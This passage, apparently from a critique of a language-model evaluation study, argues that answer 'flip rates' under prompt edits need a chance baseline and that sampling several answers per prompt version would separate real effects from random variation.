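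Flip rates need a similar baseline. Han and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer, but that answer may be only slightly more likely than another. If a model solves a problem in 60% of random attempts, two independent attempts will go from right to wrong 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, even with no edit. A harmless edit could also change the model's answer to such a problem. Sampling several answers to each version would show whether the new wording makes the model less likely to solve the problem or only changes the answer it happens to give, with the same chance of success.
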